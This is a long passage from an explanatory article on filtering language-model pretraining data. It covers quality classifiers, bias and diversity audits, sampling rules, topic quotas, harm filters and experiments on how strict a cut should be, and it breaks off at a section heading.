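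A tilt that helps on one benchmark can hurt on another. On HellaSwag, the test of sensible continuations, the FineWeb-Edu filter lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 56.0%. When Wettig and colleagues chose the proportions of topics and formats deliberately and used the filter only to rank pages within each category, accuracy rose to 62.5%.

These differences between corpora persist in the text that models generate. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a classifier to tell FineWeb-Edu from two other web corpora, and it was right 89.8% of the time. Given text generated by three models, each trained on one of the three corpora, it identified the right corpus 89.2% of the time. Filtering is only part of the cause, because the corpora's developers also extracted the text differently.

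### Filtering by resemblance to a reference set

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how a quality filter reshapes a corpus. Its scorer was a classifier rather than an LLM judge. The classifier was trained to distinguish a small reference set of supposedly good text from the pool, which was the web corpus RedPajama-V2. A document's score is the classifier's estimated probability that the document came from the reference set, and the filter keeps the highest-scoring fraction. DCLM-fasttext works the same way.

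If the classifier is as accurate as possible and its training data contain equal numbers from each source, the score is

s = r ÷ (1 + r), where r = density in the reference set ÷ density in the pool.

The ranking therefore depends on the ratio r, and a document scores highly if its type is much more common in the reference set than in the pool. Suppose encyclopedia articles make up 10% of both, while physics exercises make up 1% of the reference set and 0.01% of the pool. The articles have a ratio of 1 and a score of 0.5. The exercises have a ratio of 100 and a score of 0.99, even though the reference set contains ten times as many articles as exercises.

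Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on filtered data, varying the reference set and the fraction of data kept. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The exception was a reference set of mathematical web pages, where accuracy dropped at the strictest cuts.

They also measured each model's loss on the reference set, which is lower when the model predicts that text better. As the cut became stricter, the loss fell and then rose again for every reference set except ARC-Easy. It should have kept falling if filtering simply made the training data more like the reference set. For two of the reference sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

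The kept-distribution formula explains why. For a given document, passing is now certain or impossible, so the kept density is the pool's density divided by the kept fraction wherever r is above the cut, and zero elsewhere. Since the pool's density equals the reference density divided by r, we can also write

kept density = reference density × (1 ÷ r) ÷ kept fraction, if r is above the cut.

The filter thus also discards the types of reference text that are common in the pool. Nait Saada and colleagues summarize this as giving more weight to reference documents that are far from the pool. More precisely, their formula gives no weight to documents below the cut and, among those above it, the least weight to those with the highest ratios.

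To test this explanation, the researchers divided one reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, models trained on the filtered data got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest. The filter's tilt towards text like the highest-scoring group happened to suit the ARC-Easy benchmark. That group was closer to ARC-Easy in content, and fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on it alone improved ARC-Easy accuracy, whereas training on the whole reference set did not.

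A competing method, importance sampling, aims to match the reference set as a whole. It gave a lower loss on the reference set but worse benchmark results when the reference was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers. When the reference was ARC-Easy, matching it improved both the loss and the benchmark results.

Nait Saada and colleagues also report that training on filtered data can beat training on the reference data. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the pool, then used that selection as a very large reference set. A model trained on this set reached 50.1% accuracy, while one trained on the top 1% by resemblance to it reached 53.8%. But the reference set was itself the output of a filter, so the result is weaker evidence that filtered data can beat carefully curated text.

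Finally, they tested whether the score measures quality in a sense they call data-conditioning. One dataset is better conditioned than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second better than a model trained on the second does, which can happen because clean text is easier to learn from. When they scrambled the tokens in a varying share of documents, models trained on less scrambled data mostly did better, even on more scrambled data. The filter's scores did not produce this ordering. When the researchers split the pool into score bands, models trained on middling bands predicted the bottom 30% and the top 5% better than models trained on those two bands did.

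They conclude that the score mainly reflects similarity of style and subject. The test is demanding, since even excellent textbooks might not teach a model to predict forum posts. If a filter fails the test, its scores do not rank text from corrupted to clean, but the filter can still be useful.

With LLM judges too, any hard cut reweights the pool, and better benchmark results do not prove that the kept text is closer to what the developers wanted. But the density ratio does not apply, because an LLM judge scores a page against a rubric without information about how common that type of page is in the pool. It therefore does not inherently favor rare types. Its tilt depends on its own biases and has to be measured.

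### Checking for a tilt

The simplest check is to compare random samples from before and after the cut. Dividing a group's share of the kept documents by its share of the pool shows how much the filter raised or lowered that share. With 10,000 documents in each sample, a share of 5% has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. The comparison should cover length, source, genre and date. For example, Mansour and Heckel found a median length of 410 tokens in FineWeb and 597 in FineWeb-Edu. Date matters because recent pages are more likely to be AI-written, so a judge that overrates AI-written text would probably also favor recent pages.

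Labels for some of these features already exist. Idahl and colleagues built annotators that label documents on 18 properties, and the team has published more than three billion annotations of major corpora. Descriptive labels, such as audience or content type, are safest for this purpose because quality labels may share the judge's biases.

The team should examine each group separately, not just a single summary figure. *CuraWeb* reports that the entropy of its subject mix, a measure of how evenly documents are spread over subjects, stayed between 4.42 and 4.43 through quality filtering and deduplication. Quality filtering evidently need not concentrate a corpus on a few subjects. But entropy would not change if science and sports swapped shares, so stable entropy does not rule out a tilt.

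Tables of categories also don't show changes within each category. Wettig and colleagues measured perplexity (lower means better prediction) on held-out text from the original corpus. It was 12.1 for a model trained on the unfiltered corpus, 12.9 for one trained on data that matched only FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats, and 14.7 for one trained on data selected with the full filter. Most of the increase therefore came from changes within categories.

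To separate bias from real differences in quality, the team needs careful labels for a random sample of the pool. If scores and labels use the same scale, the bias toward a style is

(mean score − mean label) in that style − (mean score − mean label) in the other styles.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference on the same principle, subtracting the consensus of several other models from the judge's scores. In the running example, 400 labels with an error variance of 0.5, split evenly between formal and casual documents, would be enough to estimate the gap to within about 0.24 points. The sample has to include rejected documents, because among kept documents alone, the true gap of 0.71 would appear to be only 0.41, since casual documents needed more favorable errors to pass. The team can then subtract the estimated gap from the favored style's scores before applying the cut.

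This works only for features the team thought to measure. To look for others, it can train a classifier to distinguish kept documents from dropped ones. Mansour and Heckel's classifier told FineWeb from FineWeb-Edu with 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A good educational filter would also produce a recognizable corpus, so high accuracy alone doesn't indicate bias. To test for bias, the team can compare kept and dropped documents with the same audited quality. If run-to-run noise were the only error and the labels were exact, the classifier could do no better than chance. With 400 test documents, half from each group, an accuracy above 55% would be hard to attribute to chance.

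Noisy labels can produce a false alarm in this test. If the labels had an error variance of 0.5, kept documents labeled 1 in the running example would be about half a point better in true quality than dropped documents with the same label, and the classifier might detect that. Averaging several readers' labels reduces the problem. A text classifier also needs far more examples than people can label. Mansour and Heckel trained theirs on 160 million tokens from each corpus. Most of the labels would therefore have to come from a stronger model, which may share the judge's biases.

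If the classifier succeeds, removing one kind of information at a time helps show why. Mansour and Heckel's classifier distinguished C4, another web corpus, from FineWeb with 87% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% after they removed line breaks, lists and other formatting, so formatting accounted for only part of the difference between the corpora. A simpler method that used only word counts reached 63%.

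Nait Saada and colleagues found that one of their own classifiers relied on an irrelevant feature, document length. OpenOrca's texts were shorter than the pool's, and the classifier had learned to give short documents higher scores. Changing the selection of OpenOrca examples did not solve the problem until they also matched the lengths of the pool documents used for training.

The most direct way to test whether a feature biases an LLM judge is to change only that feature and score the document again, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did with style. Both versions cover the same subject, so subject cannot explain a difference in their scores. People still need to read a sample of the pairs, because a rewrite may also add an explanation or remove an error, and it would then deserve a different score.

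## Keeping variety among the selected documents

Developers filter out weak documents, which narrows the range of quality. In the running example, the variance of true quality falls from 1 in the pool to 0.58 in the top tenth, and with a perfect judge it would fall to 0.17. Filtering also unintentionally narrows the range of topics, sources and writers, because some kinds of document pass more often than others. A model trained on almost no documents about a subject is likely to handle it badly, so a team may accept a lower average quality to keep that subject in the corpus.

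### Counting topics

One simple measure of variety is the effective number of topics:

effective number of topics = e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p.

Here p is a topic's share of the corpus, the sum runs over all topics, and H is the entropy. If 24 topics are equally common, the effective number of topics is 24. If one of two topics makes up 90% of the corpus, the effective number is 1.4.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig and colleagues published topic shares that make this easy to calculate for a real filter. They selected roughly the top 15% of their corpus, once with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and once with DCLM-fasttext.

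| Topic | Unfiltered corpus | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM-fasttext filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| History | 2.3% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Fashion and beauty | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Effective number of topics (out of 24) | 21 | 15 | 19 |

With topic labels for a random 10,000 documents from each corpus, a team could estimate these effective numbers to within about 0.3.

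A team should check the individual shares as well as the effective number, because the shares can change a lot while the effective number stays nearly the same. Across the study's 24 page formats, for example, the FineWeb-Edu filter lowered the effective number only from 14.6 to 13.7, but it raised the share of encyclopedia-style articles from 3.6% to 15.2% and reduced the share of user reviews from 1.9% to 0.2%.

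The measure also ignores variety within a topic. A corpus could keep its share of health pages while losing every patient's account of an illness. A score based on distances between documents, such as the diversity score in DS², can detect some of this loss without a list of topics.

### Why near-duplicates pass or fail together

Copies of a page have the same true quality, and the judge makes the same stable errors on all of them, so their scores differ only because of run-to-run noise. In the running example, a page has a 10% chance of passing, but if one copy passes, a second copy has a 51% chance. With a distilled classifier, exact copies always pass or fail together, and near-copies almost always do.

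If the classifier overrates a poor page that has 50 copies, all 50 enter the corpus, because the filter treats each document separately. The same tends to happen with pages that a website generates from one template, since they differ only in a few names or numbers.

Removing duplicates before scoring is better than removing them afterwards and saves judge calls. If an LLM judge scores ten copies of a page separately, the chance that at least one passes is 29%, nearly three times the chance for a page with one copy. Removing the extra copies later would still leave a corpus that favors widely copied pages.

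When the open-source project Marin combined 152 open datasets, removing duplicates across all of them eliminated 2.33 billion of 18.71 billion documents, or about 12% (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*).

### Whose writing the filters reject

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the quality classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-3, which gives high scores to text that resembles Wikipedia, books and popular web articles. They applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, then compared the average scores of 968 schools with data about each school and its area.

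Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest on its own: with the other factors held equal, schools in fully urban counties scored 6.9 percentage points higher than those in fully rural ones, and doubling local home values added about 1 point. The study's estimates imply a combined gap of nearly 11 points between a school in a fully rural county and one in a fully urban county where homes cost four times as much and 30 percentage points more adults have degrees. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

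Subject and style had larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those on the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those on food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

These preferences matter more because the scores mostly did not match other ideas of good writing. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those they rate as unreliable. On 12,100 English-language exam essays, the classifier's scores correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the essay question predicted the score far better than the mark did. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning works, poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction.

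In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of writers. They used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify each site's topic, its location and, for individuals, how the owners described themselves. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site, six that assessed quality and four that checked whether the text was in English.

A filter like GPT-3's kept 38% of pages by news correspondents when it kept only the highest-scoring tenth of all pages. It removed 33% of pages by home inspectors when it removed only the lowest-scoring tenth. A set of hand-written rules removed 47% of pages from one cluster of fashion sites and 19% of pages from legal sites. Many of the rejected shopping pages were lists of product names, which probably made more sense next to the original pictures.

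Geography mattered most in the language check, which usually comes before any quality scoring. One of the language filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained names that the filter misclassified as foreign text.

Lucy and colleagues predicted that the filters would favor organizations, which can afford editors, but the filters generally favored individuals. They also unexpectedly found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores. They point out that exclusion does not always harm the writer, since some people would rather keep their work out of training data.

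None of these filters was an LLM judge. The closest evidence comes from *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts on four criteria and trained a small model to turn those choices into ratings. They then used the ratings to select a tenth of the *AboutMe* pages in two ways, with a hard cut and with a softer rule that gives every page some chance of being selected.

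| How the site's owner is described | Criterion | Kept by a hard cut | Kept by the softer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral fellow | Required expertise | 66% | 22% |
| Florist | Required expertise | 1% | 7% |
| Postdoctoral fellow | Educational value | 46% | 17% |
| Band | Educational value | 1% | 6% |
| YouTuber | Writing style | 4% | 8% |

A filter that ignored who wrote a page would keep about 10% of the pages in every row. The gap between postdoctoral fellows and bands shows that a hard cut on a reasonable criterion can nearly eliminate a group's writing. It does not measure the judge's bias, because postdoctoral fellows probably do publish more educational pages than bands do. A judge newer than GPT-3.5 might have different preferences, but a hard cut on any one criterion would exaggerate those too.

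### GPT-3's random threshold

A hard cut gives every kept document the same weight and every other document a weight of zero. Xu and colleagues treat this as a special case of reweighting, in which each document can have any chance of appearing in training. The alternatives below all use this more general form.

OpenAI used a random threshold for GPT-3. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), its developers gave each web page a classifier score between 0 and 1, then drew a new random number for that page from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small values and occasionally a large one. They kept the page if the random number was greater than 1 minus the score. In the version of the distribution they used, this gives

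chance of keeping a document = (2 − score)^−α.

A lower α makes the filter more permissive. The developers chose α = 9 to keep mostly high-scoring pages but also some that were unlike the reference text. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) uses the same rule with values of α from 1 to 8.

| Classifier score | Chance of being kept, α = 9 | Chance of being kept, α = 1 |
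|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The share of low-scoring documents in the kept set depends on how many there are to begin with. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pages score 0.1 and the other 100 score 0.9. With α = 9, the rule keeps about 3 of the low-scoring pages and 42 of the high-scoring ones, so about 6% of the kept set comes from the low group. The rule also discards the other 58 high-scoring pages.

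The random threshold reduces the effect of a page's score on selection but doesn't eliminate it. Near the middle of the scale, a page that scores 10 points lower, a difference similar to the gap between the two school areas above, has a 1.5% chance of being kept instead of 2.6%.

### Sampling by score in *QuRating*

The softer rule in *QuRating* draws documents one at a time without replacement, with probabilities that rise with the rating:

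chance of drawing document i next ∝ exp(sᵢ / τ),

where sᵢ is the document's rating and τ, the temperature, controls how much the ratings matter. As τ approaches 0, the rule takes the k highest-rated documents, which is the same as a hard cut and is known as top-k selection. As τ grows very large, the rule becomes a purely random draw.

Drawing billions of documents one by one would be slow, so *QuRating* adds an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to each document's sᵢ/τ and keeps the documents with the highest totals. This amounts to deliberately adding noise to the ratings. When the ratings are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as in *QuRating*, a temperature of 2 is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6.

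This noise does not favor any style, so it weakens the effect of the judge's biases. With the half-standard-deviation bias toward formal text from the earlier example, a hard cut that keeps about a tenth of the pool makes the corpus nearly three quarters formal. Sampling at τ = 2 would reduce that to about 56%. But the noise weakens the effect of real differences in quality just as much. The table shows this in the running example. Scores are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 before sampling, and each rule keeps a tenth of the pool.

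| Rule | Mean true quality | Variance of true quality | Kept documents worse than the pool average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut | 1.24 | 0.58 | 5% |
| Sampling, τ = 1 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 26% |
| Sampling, τ = 2 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 37% |
| Random choice | 0 | 1.00 | 50% |

Keeping a random fifth of the documents that score above the median is simpler and gives nearly the same result as τ = 1. The mean true quality would be 0.56, and 25% of the kept documents would be worse than the pool average. However, this method would exclude every document that scores below the median.

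To compare the rules, the researchers selected 30 billion tokens from a corpus of 260 billion and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters. They measured average accuracy on ten tasks and perplexity (lower is better) on held-out text from the original corpus.

| Criterion | Accuracy, hard cut | Accuracy, τ = 2 | Perplexity, hard cut | Perplexity, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 43.4% | 45.0% | 10.53 | 8.90 |
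| Facts and trivia | 45.8% | 46.2% | 10.56 | 8.91 |
| Educational value | 46.7% | 46.7% | 10.59 | 8.91 |
| Required expertise | 43.9% | 46.0% | 11.54 | 8.93 |

A model trained on randomly chosen documents, with no filter, had an accuracy of 44.9% and a perplexity of 8.96. A hard cut was worse than random choice for two of the four criteria, while sampling was at least as good for all four.

With educational value as the criterion, the hard cut and sampling tied overall but did well on different tasks. The hard cut did better on reading comprehension (54.7% vs. 53.3%), while sampling did better on common sense (56.3% vs. 54.9%) and world knowledge (15.7% vs. 14.4%). Sampling by educational value also beat random choice on all ten tasks. If these results from small models hold for larger ones, a softer rule such as sampling is a good choice for a model that has to do many different things,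 and a hard cut suits a narrower purpose.

The perplexity results are weaker evidence. The held-out text came from the same corpus as the training data, so a nearly random sample was bound to resemble it more closely. Every rule also kept the original proportions of web pages, books, code and other sources. The hard cut therefore had quotas by source and might have done worse without them.

### Quotas within each topic

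A quota sets how much text to take from each topic. The team labels every document with a topic, chooses each topic's share of the final corpus, and then takes the highest-scoring documents in each topic until they fill its quota. The score cutoff therefore differs from topic to topic.

Wettig and colleagues did this with combinations of topic and format. They had a large Llama model label a sample of pages, then trained a 140-million-parameter classifier to imitate it. To choose the shares, they trained 512 very small models on random mixtures and fitted a regression to predict performance on two benchmarks from the mixture. Combining these quotas with the FineWeb-Edu filter raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 54.2% to 56.2%. With DCLM-fasttext, it rose from 55.1% to 56.1%.

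The effective number of topics in the chosen mixture was about 15, the same as for the FineWeb-Edu filter alone, so greater variety does not seem to explain the improvement. A quarter of the mixture was science and technology. The quotas seem to have helped by making the mix of topics more useful for the benchmarks, such as by including more home and hobby pages for HellaSwag. A team that wants variety for its own sake has to choose its quotas for that purpose.

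Quotas lower the average quality of the selected documents when topics really differ in quality. Suppose a pool contains two equally common topics with mean true qualities of 0.5 and −0.5, and the judge is as noisy as in the running example. A single score cutoff that keeps a tenth of the pool would keep 15.7% of the better topic and 4.3% of the other, and the kept documents would have a mean true quality of 1.46. Keeping a tenth of each topic would lower that mean to 1.24. The lowest-scoring documents that the quota admits from the worse topic would have an expected quality of 0.41, while the highest-scoring documents it rejects from the better topic would have an expected quality of 1.40.

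If careful labels showed that the two topics were equally good and the judge had underrated the second by a point, the same quota would improve the corpus.

A small topic may also run out of documents, so the team has to leave the topic's quota unfilled or repeat pages. In more than 2,000 training runs for *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues found that repeating scarce data too often brings diminishing returns and eventually overfitting, where the model memorizes the examples instead of learning from them. To limit such repetition, Wettig and colleagues capped each topic and format at 6.5 times its original share.

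### Learned weights in Marin's Datakit

Marin's data pipeline, Datakit, removes duplicates and benchmark answers, then assigns each document to one of 40 topics and one of five quality bands, which gives 200 buckets. It sets the band boundaries separately for code, prose, mathematics and other types of content, so a quality scorer that gives code lower scores than prose does not push most of the code into the bottom band. Datakit does not rely on one fixed cut. Held explains that low-quality documents can still be useful because much of what a model encounters in use will be messy.

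To decide how often to sample from each bucket, the team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures, tested them on benchmarks, and fitted a regression that predicts performance from the 200 sampling weights. Those predictions guided the mixture for the large training run. Unlike a hand-chosen quota, the regression can give more weight to middling pages about cooking than to excellent pages about celebrities if the small models did better with the cooking pages.

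This method requires more than a thousand training runs, which is still only about five per weight, so the regression estimates many of the weights imprecisely. Picking the mixture with the best predicted result then risks the winner's curse again. Wettig and colleagues found that their own regression ranked held-out mixtures well, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, but only for very small models. In their survey, Xu and colleagues conclude that evidence for transfer between model sizes is still limited. The weights also preserve a topic only if it helps on the chosen benchmarks, so a subject that no benchmark covers could nearly disappear.

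Weighting individual documents is an option that takes less compute. *Gaperon* (2025) trained a family of English and French models, using one classifier's quality scores both to filter web pages and to decide how often to sample the pages that remained.

### Widening the pool instead

A team can also gain variety by adding sources of scores while keeping a strict cut. The two classifiers in *Nemotron-CC* overlapped so little that their lists of top 1,000 web domains together covered 1,632 domains. The drawback, as with taking the higher of two scores, is that a page gets in if either classifier overrates it.

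Some of the web is lost before any scoring, when developers extract the text from each page's code, because most use a single tool for this. The Decoder's *Current language model training leaves large parts of the internet on the table* describes an experiment in which researchers put the output of three such tools through the same filters. Only 39% of the pages that passed did so with more than one tool. Combining all three yielded up to 71% more text with no loss in benchmark performance, and better pages than using one tool with looser filters.

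### Harm filters

Soft rules are much riskier when the filter is meant to keep dangerous text out. In the 500-million-document corpus behind *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, about 5 million documents had the top harm score. A random rule that let through 0.2% of them, the lowest chance under GPT-3's rule, would admit about 10,000. Most would be harmless, since the audit confirmed only 2.7% of the top scores, but about 270 would be severe. That would hardly matter in a corpus of this size if they were insulting forum posts, but it might if they were working instructions for making a weapon.

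A quota that removed the worst 2% of documents in every topic would delete harmless recipes and leave most of an extremist forum in place.

Harm filters still reduce variety, because their false positives are concentrated in genres such as chemical safety data sheets. Readmitting removed documents at random is a poor remedy, because it restores truly harmful documents at the same rate as harmless ones. A better remedy is to find the genres that lost the most documents and have a stronger judge rescore the documents removed from them.

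## Testing the filter by training models on its output

The direct way to test a filter is to train models that differ only in their training data and compare them. Careful labels can show whether the filter kept documents that better fit its rubric, but not whether those documents make a better language model. The rubric may not capture what makes a document useful for training, and a training set's value depends on its size and variety as well as the quality of each document.

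### Two comparisons and a random control

A team comparing several cuts must either fix the amount of fresh text, which means filtering more raw pages for a stricter cut, or fix the pool, in which case a stricter cut leaves less text and training has to repeat it. The table assumes that each model trains on 100 billion tokens and that the fixed pool contains 200 billion.

| Kept fraction | Raw text needed for 100 billion fresh tokens | Text kept from the fixed pool | Passes over the kept text |
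|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 billion | 200 billion | 0.5 |
| 50% | 200 billion | 100 billion | 1 |
| 10% | 1,000 billion | 20 billion | 5 |
| 2% | 5,000 billion | 4 billion | 25 |

The comparison with fresh text shows which documents are better per token, while the comparison with a fixed pool shows which cut to use when raw text is limited. A strict cut can do better than a looser one in the first comparison and worse in the second.

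Both comparisons need a control model trained on a random subset the same size as the kept set. Suppose that, with a fixed pool, a model reaches 50% accuracy when trained on the top-scoring tenth of documents, 46% on a random tenth and 49% on the whole pool. Selecting by the judge's scores then raises accuracy by 4 points, while training on only a tenth of the text lowers it by 3. A team without the control would see a gain of 1 point and might conclude that its judge was nearly useless. The *QuRating* experiments included a random control, and the models trained on two of their four hard cuts did worse than that control.

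A strict filter can look better on benchmarks than it really is if it favors pages that contain the benchmark's questions. The *Gaperon* project found that neural quality filters amplify this contamination, according to Common Crawl, the nonprofit whose web archive supplies the raw text for many of these corpora. An LLM judge might well amplify it too, because a page of exam questions looks educational. The team should remove benchmark text from the pool before comparing cuts. Marin did this by deleting every document that shared an exact 13-word sequence with a benchmark, which removed 13.7 billion tokens, according to Held. Exact matching misses paraphrased questions, so it is also worth measuring loss on held-out text.

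### An early case of too much filtering

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Gao compared six filter strengths by training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 gigabytes of filtered text for each. A classifier gave high scores to web pages that resembled OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gao then applied GPT-3's random threshold, which discarded 41% of documents at the loosest setting and 93% at the strictest.

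Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose as the filter became stricter, then fell. The best setting differed between tasks and was almost never the strictest. GPT-3's developers had discarded about 98.7% of their web pages, more than Gao did at any setting. Results on several tasks were too noisy to show a trend, and Gao seems to have trained only one model per setting. The published error bars account for the choice of test questions but not for random variation between training runs.

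Gao suggests that the cause was the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. But regression to the mean alone does not make a stricter cut lower average quality, whether the threshold is fixed or random. Raising α, which sets the strictness of GPT-3's rule, from 1 to 8 multiplies a document's chance of being kept by (2 − score)^−7. This factor is 0.51 for a document that scores 0.9 and 0.011 for one that scores 0.1. The stricter setting always shifts the mix of kept documents toward higher scores, so if expected quality rises with the score throughout the range, average quality must rise too.

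The decline must therefore have another cause. The highest-scoring pages may have been less useful than those scoring somewhat lower, because of stable bias or unusually large errors in the top scores. The value of a training set may also depend on more than the average value of its documents. A model may learn less from the ten-thousandth news article than from the first short story, even if the article is better written. A shortage of text can't explain the decline, since every set was the same size.

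Gao's second experiment points to bias and lost variety. Gao used additional classifiers to estimate how much of each training set resembled books or medical abstracts. The book-like share stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The medical share dropped at a lower discard rate. In both cases, accuracy on related tasks fell at a somewhat higher discard rate than the share did. On LAMBADA, where models predict the last word of a passage from a novel, the decline began at a discard rate about 20 percentage points above the one at which the book-like share dropped.

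This evidence is limited because the book classifier had learned to distinguish books from OpenWebText, and the filter selected pages resembling OpenWebText2. The classifier's estimate of the book-like share would therefore tend to fall as the filter became stricter, even if the filter removed little fiction. A cleaner test would repeat the strictest setting with quotas that preserve each topic's and format's share of the pool. If accuracy recovered, lost variety would be the main cause. If it didn't, the next step would be to label the highest-scoring pages within each topic.

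### Why longer training favors a looser cut

Gao held the amount of fresh text fixed, but a developer with a limited pool also has to consider repetition. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied this with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. A standard filter kept the 10% of their 128 million image-caption pairs that an existing model scored as the best matches.

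When training used 128 million examples, counting repeats, models trained on the filtered set beat those trained on the whole pool by 7.5 percentage points on average across 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million, the whole pool was better. By then, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times and each pair in the unfiltered pool fewer than four times. Less strict filters followed the same pattern. With 32 million examples, keeping the top 10–20% gave the best results and keeping the top 40% the worst, and with 640 million the order reversed.

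Goyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a model in which an example's usefulness decays exponentially as training repeats it. In a simplified version, suppose the first pass over a good document is worth 2 units, the first pass over a mediocre one is worth 1, and each further pass is worth 20% less than the one before. The first five passes over the good document are then worth 2, 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82, so from the fifth pass on, a fresh mediocre document is worth more. The best cutoff therefore depends on the length of the training run as well as on the judge.

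The figure of 35 repetitions may not apply to text, because CLIP training compares each image with many captions at once, and repeated examples may lose their value at a different rate. Still, *Nemotron-CC* reports a similar trade-off for language models with 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. Training on its high-quality subset gave an MMLU score 5.6 points higher than training on DCLM, a strictly filtered web corpus. The full collection of 6.3 trillion tokens only matched DCLM, but it had four times as many distinct tokens of text not written by a model, which suited it to longer runs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained for 15 trillion tokens, almost half of them from this collection, beat Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU. This comparison is weak evidence about filtering, because the two models differed in much more than their web data.

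### When the unfiltered pool wins

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. They randomly sampled 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token collection of Common Crawl pages and applied five filters to the sample. The token counts below are calculated from the shares they report.

| Data | Share of tokens kept | Tokens |
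|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 100% | 670 million |
| Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Pages without heavy repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Pages that a classifier identified as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

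The models trained on each set had between 15 million and 1 billion parameters. They were trained for varying numbers of steps, so the smaller sets repeated many more times than the larger ones. The main measure was average loss on three text collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, which is synthetic. C4 and FineWeb-Edu are themselves filtered, so if anything, models trained on filtered data should have had an advantage.

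For the 15-million-parameter model, training on the whole pool never caught up with the four looser filters and showed no sign of doing so. For models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually beat all five filters, and the crossover came earlier in larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from the 1-billion-parameter model trained on the whole pool. As compute increased, the whole pool went from the worst choice to the best. Results on three benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

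Because 14 million tokens may be too few to train any of these models well, the researchers also gave the DCLM filter 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had left, and training on the whole pool still worked better. They did not train on random subsets of the same sizes as the filtered sets, so the experiment shows that discarding text eventually does more harm than good, but not how much of that harm the filters' choices offset.

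### How large models tolerate junk

Mohri and colleagues tested how much bad text a model can tolerate by adding junk to the pool. One kind was random strings of letters, and another was extra web pages with their words shuffled. Both hurt the smallest model. A 330-million-parameter model, given enough training, did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when shuffled tokens outnumbered original ones eight to one. In that case its loss was still falling when training ended. Shuffled pages retain some information, because a page that contains "France" and "Paris" suggests that the two are connected, whatever order its words are in.

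The team offers a simple mathematical account of why size matters. It treats the model as a linear network that can represent only r separate patterns, while the data contain more. If the kinds of text are fully distinguishable from their inputs, the smallest achievable excess error is

excess error = σ²₍ᵣ₊₁₎ + σ²₍ᵣ₊₂₎ + …,

where σ² is a pattern's contribution to the predictions, ranked from largest to smallest. With four patterns that contribute 9, 4, 2 and 1, a network with room for two has an excess error of 3, and one with room for four has none. In a small network, junk can displace useful patterns. A large one has room for both. This result assumes unlimited data, so it concerns only the model's capacity.

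It also assumes that the model can recognize junk. That assumption fails for false text that looks reliable, and Mohri and colleagues expect a model trained on enough pages that name Copenhagen as the capital of France to learn that error. They argue that such pages are rare. For questions from four MMLU subjects, they searched Common Crawl for related pages and had GPT-5-mini classify them. Pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those refuting it by at least 12 to 1. The check was brief, and the team chose subjects with rare keywords, so it is weak evidence about topics such as diet or investing, where confident errors are probably more common.

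### The estimate for all of Common Crawl

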